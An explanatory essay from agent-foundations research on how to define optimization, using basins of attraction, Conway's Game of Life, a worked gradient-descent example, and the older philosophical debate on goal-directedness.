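# Defining optimization in cellular automata and agents: persistence under disturbance and convergence to few end states

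## The question, and the Game of Life as a place to test answers

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that works on the theory of agents. Its researchers use the word "optimization" more broadly than computer scientists do, to cover a program that closes in on the square root of two, a crew building a house from a blueprint, and perhaps a tree growing to its full height. *Optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group in the field, describes optimization as something that "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space". The field does not yet have an accepted formal definition of this idea, and researchers disagree about which systems a definition should include.

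A ball released anywhere inside a valley rolls to the bottom, even if someone pushes it sideways on the way down. Billiard balls bouncing around a table also come to rest, but if someone shifts one of them a few inches while they are moving, they will probably stop in a quite different arrangement. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) counts the ball in the valley as a weak optimizing system but excludes the billiard table, because there is no set of final arrangements that the balls reach despite the nudge.

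The billiard table may count as optimizing after all. Friction stops every ball, whether or not it is nudged, so the table reliably reaches the set of states in which all the balls are at rest. It fails only if the target is a particular arrangement of the balls. Which systems should count as optimizing, and by what test, if the answer can depend on how the end state is described?

Most of the proposals appeared as posts on the web forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky published *Measuring Optimization Power* in October 2008, and Filan published *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* in August 2018. Flint's essay followed in June 2020, and Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* in 2021. Altair posted a series of drafts in March 2023, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel published *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that May. Altair and the Dovetail group have worked on the problem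 since.

### States, trajectories and basins

The terms for stating a test come from the theory of dynamical systems. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) describes a dynamical system as a set of states and a rule for moving from one state to another. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment. The ball's state has to include its velocity as well as its position, since a ball halfway up the slope and moving left has a different future from one at the same spot moving right.

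If *f* is the update rule, a system that starts in state *s* passes through *s*, *f*(*s*), *f*(*f*(*s*)) and so on. This sequence is its trajectory. (For a real ball, time is continuous and the laws of motion take the place of *f*.) When the rule is deterministic, exactly one trajectory starts from each state.

An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories move toward and then stay near. For a ball rolling with some friction in a valley with a single lowest point, the attractor is one state, in which the ball is at rest at the bottom. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead there. The basin has an edge, so if someone sets the ball down beyond the valley's rim, or pushes it hard enough to cross the rim, it rolls somewhere else.

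A perturbation is a change to the state that may divert the trajectory. Suppose a gust of wind moves the ball from *s* to another state *s′*. The ball then follows the trajectory of *s′*, and it reaches the bottom if and only if *s′* is also in the basin. So surviving a single perturbation is equivalent to starting inside the basin, but only if the state description is complete. Flint points out that the ball will not roll to the bottom if someone reshapes it into a cube. We must treat this as a change to the rule if the state includes only position and velocity, but we can treat it as a move out of the basin if the state also includes the ball's shape.

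The last term is the target set, the set of end states toward which a definition takes the system to be moving. Flint identifies it with the attractor, and the two coincide for the ball. They can differ, as the billiard table showed, because the update rule determines the attractor, while someone has to choose the target set. Flint's essay also mistakenly gives a satellite in orbit as an example of an attractor that loops through a cycle of states. By the essay's own account, a satellite knocked off course takes up a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one, so the original orbit is not an attractor even though it repeats.

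### The rules of Life

Arguments about valleys and satellites tend to get stuck on how much of the physics to include. Krakovna and Kumar moved the question to Conway's Game of Life, whose physics can be written in a few lines. Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, with a single local rule that updates them all at once. The mathematician John Conway devised it, and *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"* (Gardner, 1970) introduced it to readers of *Scientific American*.

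The grid is square and has no edges. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbors, counting the diagonal ones. At every step, or generation:

- a live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive;
- a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbors dies;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive;
- every other dead cell stays dead.

All births and deaths happen at the same time, so a player counts neighbors on the old board before changing any cells. In the terms above, a state is the whole board and *f* is this rule. The player makes no further choices after choosing the starting board.

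The textbook *Conway's Game of Life* takes as its first example a row of four live cells, which is small enough to work by hand. Here are the start and the next two generations, with O for a live cell:

```
start     first     second

. . . .   . O O .   . O O .
O O O O   . O O .   O . . O
. . . .   . O O .   . O O .
```

In the starting row, each end cell has one live neighbor and dies, while the two middle cells have two each and survive. The two dead cells directly above the middle pair and the two directly below each touch three live cells, so all four come alive. That gives the upright block of six in the first generation. Its corner cells have three live neighbors each and survive, while the two cells in its middle row have five each and die. The dead cells just to the left and right of that middle row each touch three live cells and come alive. The result is a hexagonal ring called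 a beehive. It never changes again, because every live cell has exactly two live neighbors and no dead cell has exactly three.

In much of Life, as on the billiard table, small differences at the start can matter a great deal. Conway tracked longer rows, and Gardner reported that five cells in a row end as four separate oscillating figures, six vanish, and seven settle into four beehives. A seven-cell pattern in the shape of the letter H dies out on the sixth generation. Moving its center cell up one place makes an arch, which runs for 173 generations before it settles into thirteen separate objects.

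### Blocks, gliders, eaters and ash

A few patterns recur throughout the literature on optimization in Life:

```
block   blinker   glider   eater

O O     O O O     . O .    O O . .
O O               . . O    O . O .
                  O O O    . . O .
                           . . O O
```

The block is a still life, a pattern that the rule leaves unchanged. Each of its cells has three live neighbors and so survives. The blinker switches between a horizontal and a vertical row of three cells every generation. The glider's five-cell shape reappears every four generations, shifted diagonally by one cell (down and to the right, as drawn here). On an otherwise empty board, it keeps moving this way forever.

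Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 to anyone who could prove or disprove this by the end of 1970. A team at MIT led by Bill Gosper won the prize that November with a glider gun, a stationary pattern that returns to its starting form every 30 generations and sends out a new glider each time. Because the gun keeps producing gliders, the number of live cells grows without limit.

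The eater is a seven-cell still life. According to the LifeWiki entry *Eater 1*, Gosper discovered late in 1971 that it can absorb other objects. When a glider hits it in the right way, the glider disappears and the eater deforms briefly, then returns to its original shape four generations after the collision. It can also absorb blinkers and several other common patterns.

Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to the ball in the valley, because boards that start with an eater and a glider heading toward it from various distances all end with only the eater. They compare the glider to a satellite, since a collision can redirect it and it does not recover its former path. Unlike the disturbance to the ball, the disturbance to the eater needs no outside intervention, as the glider is on the board from the start and the rule itself brings about the collision.

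A random board left to run usually ends as scattered debris, and players call the stable leftovers "ash". The best-known example starts from the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern that Conway followed for 460 generations without seeing it settle. Gardner's *The Game of Life, Part I*, a later book version of the column, reports that after 1,103 generations six gliders have escaped, leaving eight blocks, four blinkers, four beehives and three other small still lifes at the center.

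Treating cells as independent makes it easy to underestimate how much ash will remain. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a board on which each cell is live with probability 10%. After one generation, about 5% of cells are live. If the cells are still treated as independent, the estimate for the second generation is about 0.75%, and almost all the live cells should soon disappear. The independence assumption is wrong because surviving cells are next to other survivors, and clusters that have become stable tend to stay.

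Ash raises the same difficulty for a definition of optimization as the resting billiard balls. Random boards converge on a few types of object, but the arrangement of those objects differs from board to board. Whether a board counts as having reached a small target set depends on whether the target is "nothing but ash" or one particular layout of it.

### Why researchers use Life

ARC picked Life over real physics because Life is much simpler. Krakovna and Kumar chose it because it has no built-in line between an agent and its environment. Most practical work on AI starts by drawing that line. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the designers specify which signals pass in and which actions pass out. Krakovna and Kumar expect such a line to fail for highly capable systems, and they also worry about agents that emerge inside a system where no one designed an interface.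 In Life, a pattern and its surroundings consist of the same kind of cells under the same rule, and a stray glider can hit any part of a pattern, including any part someone might call its memory or controls.

The Game of Life is also deterministic. Each starting board has only one future, so a claim that a pattern reaches a certain end state is either true or false for that board, without any need for probabilities. Although the rule is simple, a Life board can in principle do anything a computer program can. Gliders can carry signals, collisions between them can act as logic gates, and people have built working programmable computers from these parts.

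The examples from Life so far are modest, especially for the agent-like systems that motivated the work. Flint describes a robot that pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley whatever stands in its way. As a counterpart in Life, Krakovna and Kumar imagine a "mobile eater" that moves about the board looking for patterns to consume, but they label it hypothetical.

### Defining, measuring and detecting

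Discussions of optimization often confuse defining it, measuring it, and detecting it. Defining optimization means saying what makes a system an optimizing one. Measuring it means quantifying how much has occurred. Detecting it means working out, with limited evidence and computing time, whether a particular system is optimizing.

An exchange in the comments under MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post shows how the first two get confused. Yudkowsky's proposal measures optimization by how improbable such a good outcome would have been without it. One reader objected that no outcome would be improbable to someone who knew everything about a system, so nothing would ever be an optimizer. Altair replied that the reader had mistaken a measure for a definition. Length measures how much of an object there is, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. Altair defines optimization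 as the movement of a system's state up some ordering of states from worse to better, and the improbability only measures how far it has moved. Another commenter objected that length belongs to the object, whereas improbability depends on what the observer expected. That seems right, and it is a problem for the measure, but it doesn't undermine Altair's distinction between a measure and a definition.

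A measure can also be exactly defined but impractical to calculate. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for judging rougher methods.

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* notes that a formal definition would determine in principle whether a system is optimizing, but might not give anyone a way to find out. The group therefore treats finding effective tests, with whatever approximations they need, as a separate research problem. In Life, for example, no algorithm can decide whether a starting pattern will ever lead to a target pattern for every possible pair. So a definition that depends on whether a board eventually reaches a target can be precise even though no algorithm can apply it in every case.

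Sometimes optimization has to be detected from the outcome alone. In an introductory draft, Altair imagines space probes landing all over a planet whose surface is hidden by fog. The probes roll long distances and bunch together, so an observer who has never seen the ground can infer that it has craters. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair suggests looking for end states that have an unusually short description, such as a run of twenty heads among coin flips. Where the optimizing seems to come from one region of the system, Altair would also test whether that region keeps pushing toward the same result in other environments, or look inside it for sensors, actuators and an encoded goal.

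In the bottle-cap post, Filan worries that engineers may unknowingly train a neural network that does its own optimization toward a goal they did not intend. They would like to avoid running the network to see what it does, so Filan asks for a definition that someone could check against a program's source code before the program runs. This rules out any test that consists of watching where the system ends up. In a later review of the post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, no one had produced such a definition.

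## Convergence from many starting points to a small target set

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a target set from anywhere in a larger set of states, called its basin of attraction. The system must also keep moving toward the same target set despite perturbations.

Flint treats everything involved as one system, rather than starting with an agent and asking what it does to its surroundings. For a house under construction, the system is the crew, the materials and the site. Flint imagines sealing them in a chamber with food, beds, lighting, a power source, a blueprint, and enough incentive to keep the crew working. Whatever happens next follows from the starting arrangement and the laws of physics. The basin is every arrangement with a living crew and usable materials, and the target set is every arrangement in which the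 materials form the house in the blueprint.

Suppose an intruder takes down a few walls at night and moves the lumber. In the morning the crew finds the lumber and rebuilds the walls. If the intruder instead scrambled the atoms in the chamber so thoroughly that no living people were left, no house would appear. Flint says that a system that has left its basin in this way "dies", and he applies the term to balls and valleys as well as to living things.

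Nothing outside a closed system can disturb it, so the perturbation has to be a thought experiment in which we stop the system, change its state, and work out where it would go from there.

### The tree, the billiard table, the satellite and the universe

Another of Flint's examples is a cube of soil and air, 100 meters on a side, with one tree in it. Most ways of arranging the atoms in the cube would give a hazy gas. Very few would include soil, and even fewer would include a living tree. The basin is every arrangement with a viable tree, even if it is still a seed. The target set is every arrangement in which the tree has grown as large as it can, given its soil, its air and the difficulty of moving sugar up and down a tall trunk. The tree keeps growing if someone picks off leaves or saws off a branch. Flint adds that a tree cut at the base will sprout a new trunk, which is true of a willow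 but not of most pines. He counts the tree as a highly robust optimizing system.

Sawing off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but this doesn't matter to Flint because the target set includes full-grown trees of every shape. He treats the billiard table more strictly, excluding it because moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest.

The same reasoning would exclude the tree. If the tree's target set can include every full-grown shape, then the table's can include every arrangement of balls at rest, and the table always reaches one of those. That set is also small, because states in which every ball has zero velocity are a tiny fraction of the table's possible states. When a reader complained that the definition lets in almost anything, Flint conceded that a table of billiard balls qualifies in a sense, as does a ball rolling downhill. That seems right, so the essay's verdict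 on the table holds only for the target set Flint chose.

The satellite's motion isn't chaotic, so a small nudge has only a small effect, but that effect never goes away. Flint therefore denies that the satellite is an optimizing system. He also mistakenly lists its orbit among the attractors, calling it a limit cycle.

A limit cycle is a loop of states that nearby trajectories approach over time. The pendulum of a grandfather clock has a limit cycle. The clock's falling weight replaces the energy lost to friction, and after a push the pendulum gradually returns to its usual swing. A pendulum without friction also repeats its swing, but it has no limit cycle because a push leaves it swinging a little wider from then on. The disturbance neither grows nor fades, which mathematicians call neutral stability.

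Whether a loop attracts depends on λ, the factor by which each trip around the loop multiplies a small disturbance. If λ is between −1 and 1, the disturbance fades and the loop attracts. If λ is below −1 or above 1, the disturbance grows. A satellite pushed into an orbit one kilometer higher will still be one kilometer higher on the next trip around, so λ for the height of the orbit is exactly 1.

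That assumes there is no air. In a low orbit, thin air slows a satellite until it falls, and we could describe it as an optimizing system whose target set is wreckage on the ground. If engineers add thrusters that correct its course, the original orbit becomes an attractor until the fuel runs out.

Flint also asks whether the whole universe is an optimizing system whose target is thermodynamic equilibrium, where matter is spread out almost evenly. He answers that it isn't, or is at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are at or close to equilibrium. The target set is therefore almost as large as the basin. The only starting points outside the target set are extremely rare arrangements, like the present one, that contain stars and galaxies. A similar comparison of sizes rules out a capped bottle, which only keeps in the water that was already there.

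### Working out a basin

The essay's example from computing is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which means repeatedly taking a small step downhill on some function. The function is (*x*² − 2)². It is zero when *x* is √2 or −√2 and positive everywhere else, and its slope at *x* is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). At each step, the program multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from its current estimate:

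*x* → *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

It stops when the slope is within 0.00000001 of zero.

At a starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The one after that is about 1.008. The estimate reaches about 1.29 after 100 steps, and the program stops after about 1,300 steps.

Suppose someone pauses the program and overwrites the estimate with 10. The next two estimates are 6.08 and 5.23, and the program still arrives at √2. Flint points out that this is unusual. In most programs, overwriting a variable midway either has no effect, because the program doesn't use the variable, or causes a crash or a wrong answer.

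However, Flint gets the basin wrong. He writes that the first estimate can be "any number whatsoever", and he gives the set of starting points as every number that the computer can represent. We can check this by rearranging the update rule:

*x* → *x*(1.008 − 0.004*x*²)

Each step multiplies the estimate by the quantity in brackets, which is positive when the estimate is between about −15.87 and 15.87 (±√252). The estimate therefore keeps its sign, so positive estimates in this range converge to √2 and negative ones to −√2. Overwriting the estimate with −0.1 is enough to get the wrong root. At zero the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately and returns zero. It does the same for any estimate within about a billionth of zero.

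Beyond 15.87 in either direction the multiplier is negative, and the estimate jumps to the other side of zero. Beyond about 22.4 (the square root of 502), each jump also lands further out than the one before. Here is what happens after someone overwrites the estimate with various numbers:

| New estimate | Estimates that follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.08, 5.23, ... | √2 |
| −0.1 | −0.1008, −0.1016, ... | −√2 |
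| 0 | none | stops at 0 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30, ... | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46, 3.81, ... | √2 |
| 23 | −25.48, 40.51, −225, ... | grows until the program crashes |

So the basin of √2 consists of separate ranges of numbers. It includes 10 and 22 but not 20, and it includes −18, because one step from there leads to 5.18. Between 15.87 and 22.4, the basins of the two roots alternate in bands that narrow toward the outer edge, each about a fifth as wide as the last.

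If we put both roots in the target set, the basin would be almost everything between −22.4 and 22.4, apart from zero. Those limits depend on the step size as well as the function (*x*² − 2)². If the step size is *s*, the outer limit is √(2 + 1/(2*s*)), so raising *s* from 0.001 to 0.01 brings the limit down from 22.4 to about 7.2. We therefore have to calculate a program's basin from its update rule, because the function it is supposed to minimize isn't enough to determine it.

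Flint makes the same mistake more generally when he assumes that gradient descent on any convex, or bowl-shaped, function will always reach the lowest point given enough time. The simplest such function is *x*², whose slope is 2*x*. With a step size of 1, each estimate *x* becomes −*x*, and the program alternates between the two forever.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out in the comments that Flint hadn't defined what it means to move "toward" a target set. It could mean that the system has to reach the set, or that it has to get closer, in which case the definition needs a measure of distance. Requiring the system to get closer at every step would be too strict. Starting from 22, the program's first step takes it to −20.4, which is further from √2, but it still gets there eventually.

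The target set also needs some tolerance. Flint writes that a disturbed run, given time to converge fully, will match an undisturbed one bit for bit. The program in the essay stops slightly early, so runs that approach √2 from above and from below will finish about a billionth apart. When a reader asked about the last digit, Flint agreed that most numerical algorithms aren't quite as stable as he had claimed. Making the target set a very short interval around √2 easily solves this problem. Another of Ngo's examples is harder to accommodate, because someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final speed at which to stop. Flint accepted that a target set can't describe a goal that has a direction but no end state.

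### How much disturbance a system can take

Flint measures robustness by the number of dimensions along which a disturbance can occur without changing where the system ends up, and by the size of the disturbance the system can absorb along each. A dimension is one independent way in which the state can vary. For example, a self-driving car may be robust to being moved to another place on the road, but not to changes in the memory that holds its code.

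A ball alone in a valley rolls to the bottom despite changes in its position and velocity, but a barrier across the slope stops it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A capable enough robot would lift the ball over the barrier and could deal with many other obstacles that gravity can't. The target set is the same, but the system reaches it under a much wider range of disturbances. Flint therefore thinks of optimization as a matter of degree, with the ball alone near the weak end of the scale.

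The robot also makes the system more fragile in some ways. Cutting a wire or flipping a single bit of critical code could disable the robot or make it push the ball uphill, whereas hardly any microscopic change would keep a lone ball from rolling down. Flint acknowledges this and still ranks the ball with the robot as more robust. That ranking is plausible, but he has no rule for weighing the system's new ability to overcome barriers against its new vulnerability to damage such as a cut wire.

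The square-root program illustrates another problem with counting dimensions. Overwriting its step size with 1 makes the estimate diverge, for example from 1 to 5 and then to −455. But overwriting the variable that holds (*x*² − 2)² has no effect, because the program never uses that value. Counting dimensions treats surviving this change as robustness, so a programmer could raise the program's measured robustness indefinitely by adding unused variables. It would be better to count only the disturbances that the system has to correct, such as a change to the current estimate.

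### Whether the perturbation clause adds anything

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, argued in a review of *The ground of optimization* that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant. A system recovers from a perturbation exactly when its new state is still in the basin, and the definition already requires it to converge from every state there. Without those words, the definition describes an ordinary attractor.

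In the valley example, the robot makes the system more robust by enlarging its basin. A complete description of the state would include any barriers as well as the ball's position, and states with a barrier above the bottom of the valley are in the basin only when there is a robot. Flint gives the basin as every position of the ball in the valley, with or without the robot, which leaves out the barriers.

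The square-root program brings only one variable to a final value, while the rest of the computer can be in any number of states. Flint didn't know whether dynamical systems theory covers attractors of this kind, and Kosoy replied that they are completely standard. The attractor is the set of all states in which that variable has its final value, regardless of the other variables.

One possible reply to the redundancy argument is that disturbances may come faster than the system can recover. Suppose the program has reached √2 and someone starts subtracting 0.004 from the estimate after every step. The estimate falls to 1, where the program adds back 0.004 each time, and stays there. If the person subtracts 0.005 instead, the program can't keep up, because it never adds more than about 0.0044 per step between 0 and √2. The estimate passes zero after roughly 1,000 steps and ends up near −1.66.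 The program would have recovered from each subtraction if it had had enough time before the next one.

Kosoy could answer that, in a closed system, whoever does the subtracting is also part of the system. If we include that person in the state, we can again learn everything from the basin. This is correct, but that basin belongs to a different system, and we couldn't have worked it out from the program alone.

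Even for a single disturbance, the size of a basin doesn't tell us how large a disturbance the system can withstand from a given state. An estimate of 5 can fall by almost 5 or rise by more than 10, and the program will still find √2. An estimate of 22 is also in the basin, but raising it to 22.2 makes the program find −√2. The perturbation clause could therefore add a real requirement if it specified how large the disturbances may be and how often they may come. Flint's version specifies neither, so Kosoy's criticism still applies. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts that even very simple attractors count as optimizing.

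### How much smaller the target set has to be

Flint words the definition in three ways that don't always agree. The opening summary describes a closed system that moves from a broad basin to a "small" target set. In the introduction, "some part of the universe" moves to a small target set. The formal statement again covers the whole system, but requires only that the basin be larger than the target set.

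In comments that a colleague posted under *The ground of optimization*, a reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory noticed the differences and objected that Flint had no criterion for how large either set should be. For example, the universe satisfies the formal statement because not quite all of its possible states are equilibrium states, but it fails the other two because almost all of them are. The same would be true of any system that reliably avoids just one of its possible states.

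It also matters whether the whole system converges or only part of it. As the crew builds the house, the lumber becomes more orderly, but the rest of the chamber doesn't, because the crew eats the food and gives off heat. In a December 2025 LessWrong post, Daniel C also uses the example of a house and argues that only part of a closed system can converge in this way. Of the three wordings, the one in Flint's introduction is the safest on this point.

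Flint sets no threshold for optimization because he treats it as a matter of degree. Ngo had asked about a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe, where nothing ever happens. Flint replied that the degree of optimization can be measured by comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin. For the rock, the two are equal, so the degree is zero. The universe as a whole is barely above zero on this scale, which fits his description of it as extremely weak.

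The reader at Johns Hopkins would rank the universe the other way, because she considers a system a strong optimizer if it brings nearly every state in its basin into the target set. Her criterion measures how reliably the system arrives, whereas Flint measures how much its arrival narrows down the possibilities. If almost every state is already in the target set, reaching it narrows them very little.

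A scale removes the need for a threshold only if the sizes are meaningful. Another commenter considered a program that only sets a variable to zero. If the variable has 32 bits, about four billion starting values lead to one final value. If it has 64 bits, the basin is about four billion times larger, so the program optimizes far more strongly by Flint's measure, although the task is no harder.

### Solving a problem in one step

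John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, objected that the definition depends on time, because a system has to start outside the target set and later end up inside it. But some programs find the best answer without making a series of improving guesses. To minimize *x*² − 6*x* + 10, for instance, a program can work out that the slope is 2*x* − 6, set this to zero, and solve for *x* = 3. Wentworth saw no reason to deny that such a program is an optimizer. He also noted that the problem, finding the *x* that gives the expression its lowest value, does not involve time.

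Flint replied that one-step solutions are very rare in practice, because even a problem with an exact formula often involves a calculation, such as a square root, that computers carry out by repeated improvement. He also wrote that people generally solve systems of linear equations iteratively because the direct method, Gaussian elimination, is too unstable. This is an overstatement, as standard numerical software routinely uses Gaussian elimination with some reordering of the equations. Wentworth replied that when a program refines its estimate of a square root for use in a formula, it is converging on the answer to a smaller problem, and the definition still doesn't apply to the problem that the formula solves.

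Another commenter tried to fit the one-step program into the definition. Before the program runs, the part of memory reserved for the answer could contain anything, and afterward it contains 3, so the basin is large and the target set has one member. Wentworth answered that this would be true of any deterministic program that produces an output, and asked whether every program was an optimizer. "Pretty much, yes," the commenter replied. Flint can't easily accept that, because the essay gives a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass as an example of a system that doesn't optimize.

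Unlike the one-step program, gradient descent has a current estimate, which it will repair if someone spoils it. A third commenter suggested calling anything that finds the highest value a "maximizer" and any process that starts in one state and moves to better ones an "optimizer". A program could then be either one without being the other. Gradient descent that gets stuck in a shallow dip, for example, would be an optimizer but not a maximizer, because it still improves on its starting point. This suggestion fits Flint's examples well, since the crew, the tree and the square-root program all make progress over time and recover from setbacks, and the tree doesn't solve any problem in Wentworth's sense.

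## Should a ball rolling into a valley count?

The Dovetail group accepts that any definition of optimization by convergence includes the ball in the valley, along with every other ordinary attractor. In *Defining optimization*, the group classes attractors as "boring optimization" and agents as a more interesting kind within the same broad category. People who resist this usually feel that optimization should be surprising or impressive, unlike a ball rolling downhill.

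Philosophers of science had the same argument from the 1940s onward, mostly about a marble in a bowl. They were asking what makes a system goal-directed, and many of them also answered in terms of convergence and persistence under disturbance. Ernest Nagel, who worked out one of the most detailed definitions, wanted to exclude the marble. He thought that if every process that restores an equilibrium were goal-directed, the term would apply to almost everything and would be superfluous. Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the search for a condition that excludes such systems the "equilibrium problem" and argues that no condition on how a system works will solve it.

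### Purpose as feedback

The debate began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

The three authors studied objects only by their inputs and outputs. They called behavior active if the object supplies the energy for it, and purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to some final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition, so its behavior isn't purposeful. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully and also uses negative feedback, so its remaining distance from the target controls what it does next. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior that uses this kind of feedback.

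Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. If a machine steering toward a moving light overshoots, it may get a stronger signal to turn back and overshoot further on the other side, swinging more and more widely. The square-root program does much the same when its estimate starts beyond 22.4. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such a machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

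A rolling ball seems to count as passive on this scheme because whoever lifted it supplied the energy, but that depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system includes the valley and gravity, as it would for Flint, the energy was inside it all along. The energy test is also too strict in other cases, since the authors classify a soaring bird as passive.

Requiring feedback doesn't clearly exclude the ball either. If a small ball of mass *m* is at a horizontal distance *x* from the center of a round bowl of radius *R*, the force pushing it back along the surface is *mgx*/*R*, where *g* is the strength of gravity. This force is proportional to *x*, and a heater follows a rule of the same form if its output rises in proportion to how cold the room is. To tell the two apart, we have to look for a part that detects the error, but Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left internal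 structure out of their method.

Two of the three, Rosenblueth and Wiener, later became more lenient. In 1950 they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of goal-directed systems, according to Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024). Tugby suspects that they would also have accepted the ball.

### Plasticity and persistence

Other writers looked for a pattern in the behavior that didn't depend on feedback. Russell (1945), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, saw goal-directedness in the growth and physiology of organisms as well as in their behavior. Braithwaite and Nagel tried to state what such cases have in common without using words like "goal", and settled on two properties. Behavior is plastic if it reaches the same result from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it adjusts when something would otherwise prevent that result. These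 properties correspond closely to the two halves of Flint's definition.

Nagel's favorite example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. In his simplified account, the muscles release water into the blood and the kidneys remove it. A change in the muscles' rate is a "primary variation" if it would move the blood away from about 90% water while the kidneys' rate stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" if the kidneys' rate then changes in a way that keeps the blood near 90% or brings it back. For Nagel, a system that compensates for a wider range of primary variations is more directively organized.

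In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff called a match of this kind "directive correlation". One example is an anti-aircraft gun tracking a plane. The plane's current position affects where the plane will be in ten seconds and, through the gun's tracking device, where the gun will point. The aim and the plane's later position are directively correlated if the gun would also have pointed at the right place had the plane been in any of a range of other positions.

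W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, used the term "essential variables" for quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature. In 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine with four linked units, each with a needle that currents from all four could move. If a needle strayed too far, a switch kept changing that unit's wiring at random until the needles settled. The homeostat could therefore recover even if someone reversed one of its connections. But it still has the equilibrium problem, because if we include the switch positions in the machine's state, its settled state is an ordinary attractor, as Kosoy argued about Flint's examples.

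A marble in a bowl shows plasticity because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the sides, and persistence because it returns there after a flick. Nagel therefore needed a further condition to exclude it.

### Nagel's independence condition

The extra condition, which Nagel took from Sommerhoff, is that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The condition is meant to exclude cases where the disturbance and the correction match only because a law of nature ties them together.

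Nagel's example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outward as it speeds up, and a linkage then reduces the flow of steam. If the governor is disconnected, the arms can be at any angle whatever the engine's speed. The angle normally matches the speed because of how someone connected the parts.

In a given bowl, the marble's position *x* fixes the force on it at *mgx*/*R*, so the two aren't free in this way. Doubling *x* always doubles the force. The same formula applies to a pendulum, with the length of the string in place of *R*.

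| System | What the disturbance changes | What corrects it | Can they vary separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Position | Force from the slope | No, if the valley's shape is fixed |
| Pendulum | Position of the bob | Force along the arc | No, if the string's length is fixed |
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Heater output | Yes, if someone disconnects the control wire |
| Eater in Life | Cells that the glider hits | Neighboring cells | Unclear |

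Bedau points out that Nagel never made clear which variables have to be independent. If any two are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band passes Nagel's test, because the local temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet passes. Requiring the two forces to work together would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood.

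Read naturally, the condition requires the disturbance to be independent of the correction. This excludes all these pendulums, but it also excludes a working thermostat, which is meant to make the heater match the temperature. Nagel therefore revised the condition to ignore any match that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that the marble then meets the condition again, because its match also depends on how the system is put together. If someone smashes the bowl, the marble's position no longer produces a matching force.

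Nagel could answer that the governor's arms still have an angle after someone disconnects them, whereas a marble on a flat floor has no restoring force left to vary. But we could choose the slope under the marble as the second variable. On a flexible sheet, a person could give that spot any slope, and a bowl is in effect a sheet fixed in one shape. So Nagel's condition excludes the marble only if we treat the bowl's shape as background and the governor's linkage as part of the system. This seems to me a weakness, and Nagel saw a similar one. He conceded that the engine would no longer count as goal-directed if the relation between the governor and the engine's speed were itself a law of nature.

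Nagel had expressed a broader doubt in 1961, leaving open whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each was heading for its natural place, but they stopped once they understood the physics better. Suppes (2012) quotes the passage in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*.

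Life has one explicit law, and everything else is the arrangement of cells, but the condition still gives three different answers depending on how it is read. If it requires only that each cell can vary separately from the others, every pattern passes, because any combination of live and dead cells is a legal board. If it requires that a correction not follow from the same law as the disturbance, every pattern fails, because the rule determines everything that happens. If it requires that the correcting part can be disconnected and left intact, like the governor, some patterns could pass and others fail. The eater fails because if a player deletes any of its seven live cells, at least one other cell changes in the next generation. A machine that used a stream of gliders to carry signals from a detector to a repair unit would pass, because a player could block the stream and leave both parts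 running.

The third version is the most useful of the three, although it isn't quite what Nagel wrote.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty, about systems that never reach their goals. In one of his examples, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. The cat is surely trying to catch a mouse, but its behavior can't be plastic with respect to that goal, because no causal path leads to a caught mouse, let alone several. *Teleology* also covers his example of a dog that paws at the door of a cave and never gets out.

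If we drop the requirement of success, the crouching fits other goals equally well, and we cannot tell from what happens which goal is the right one.

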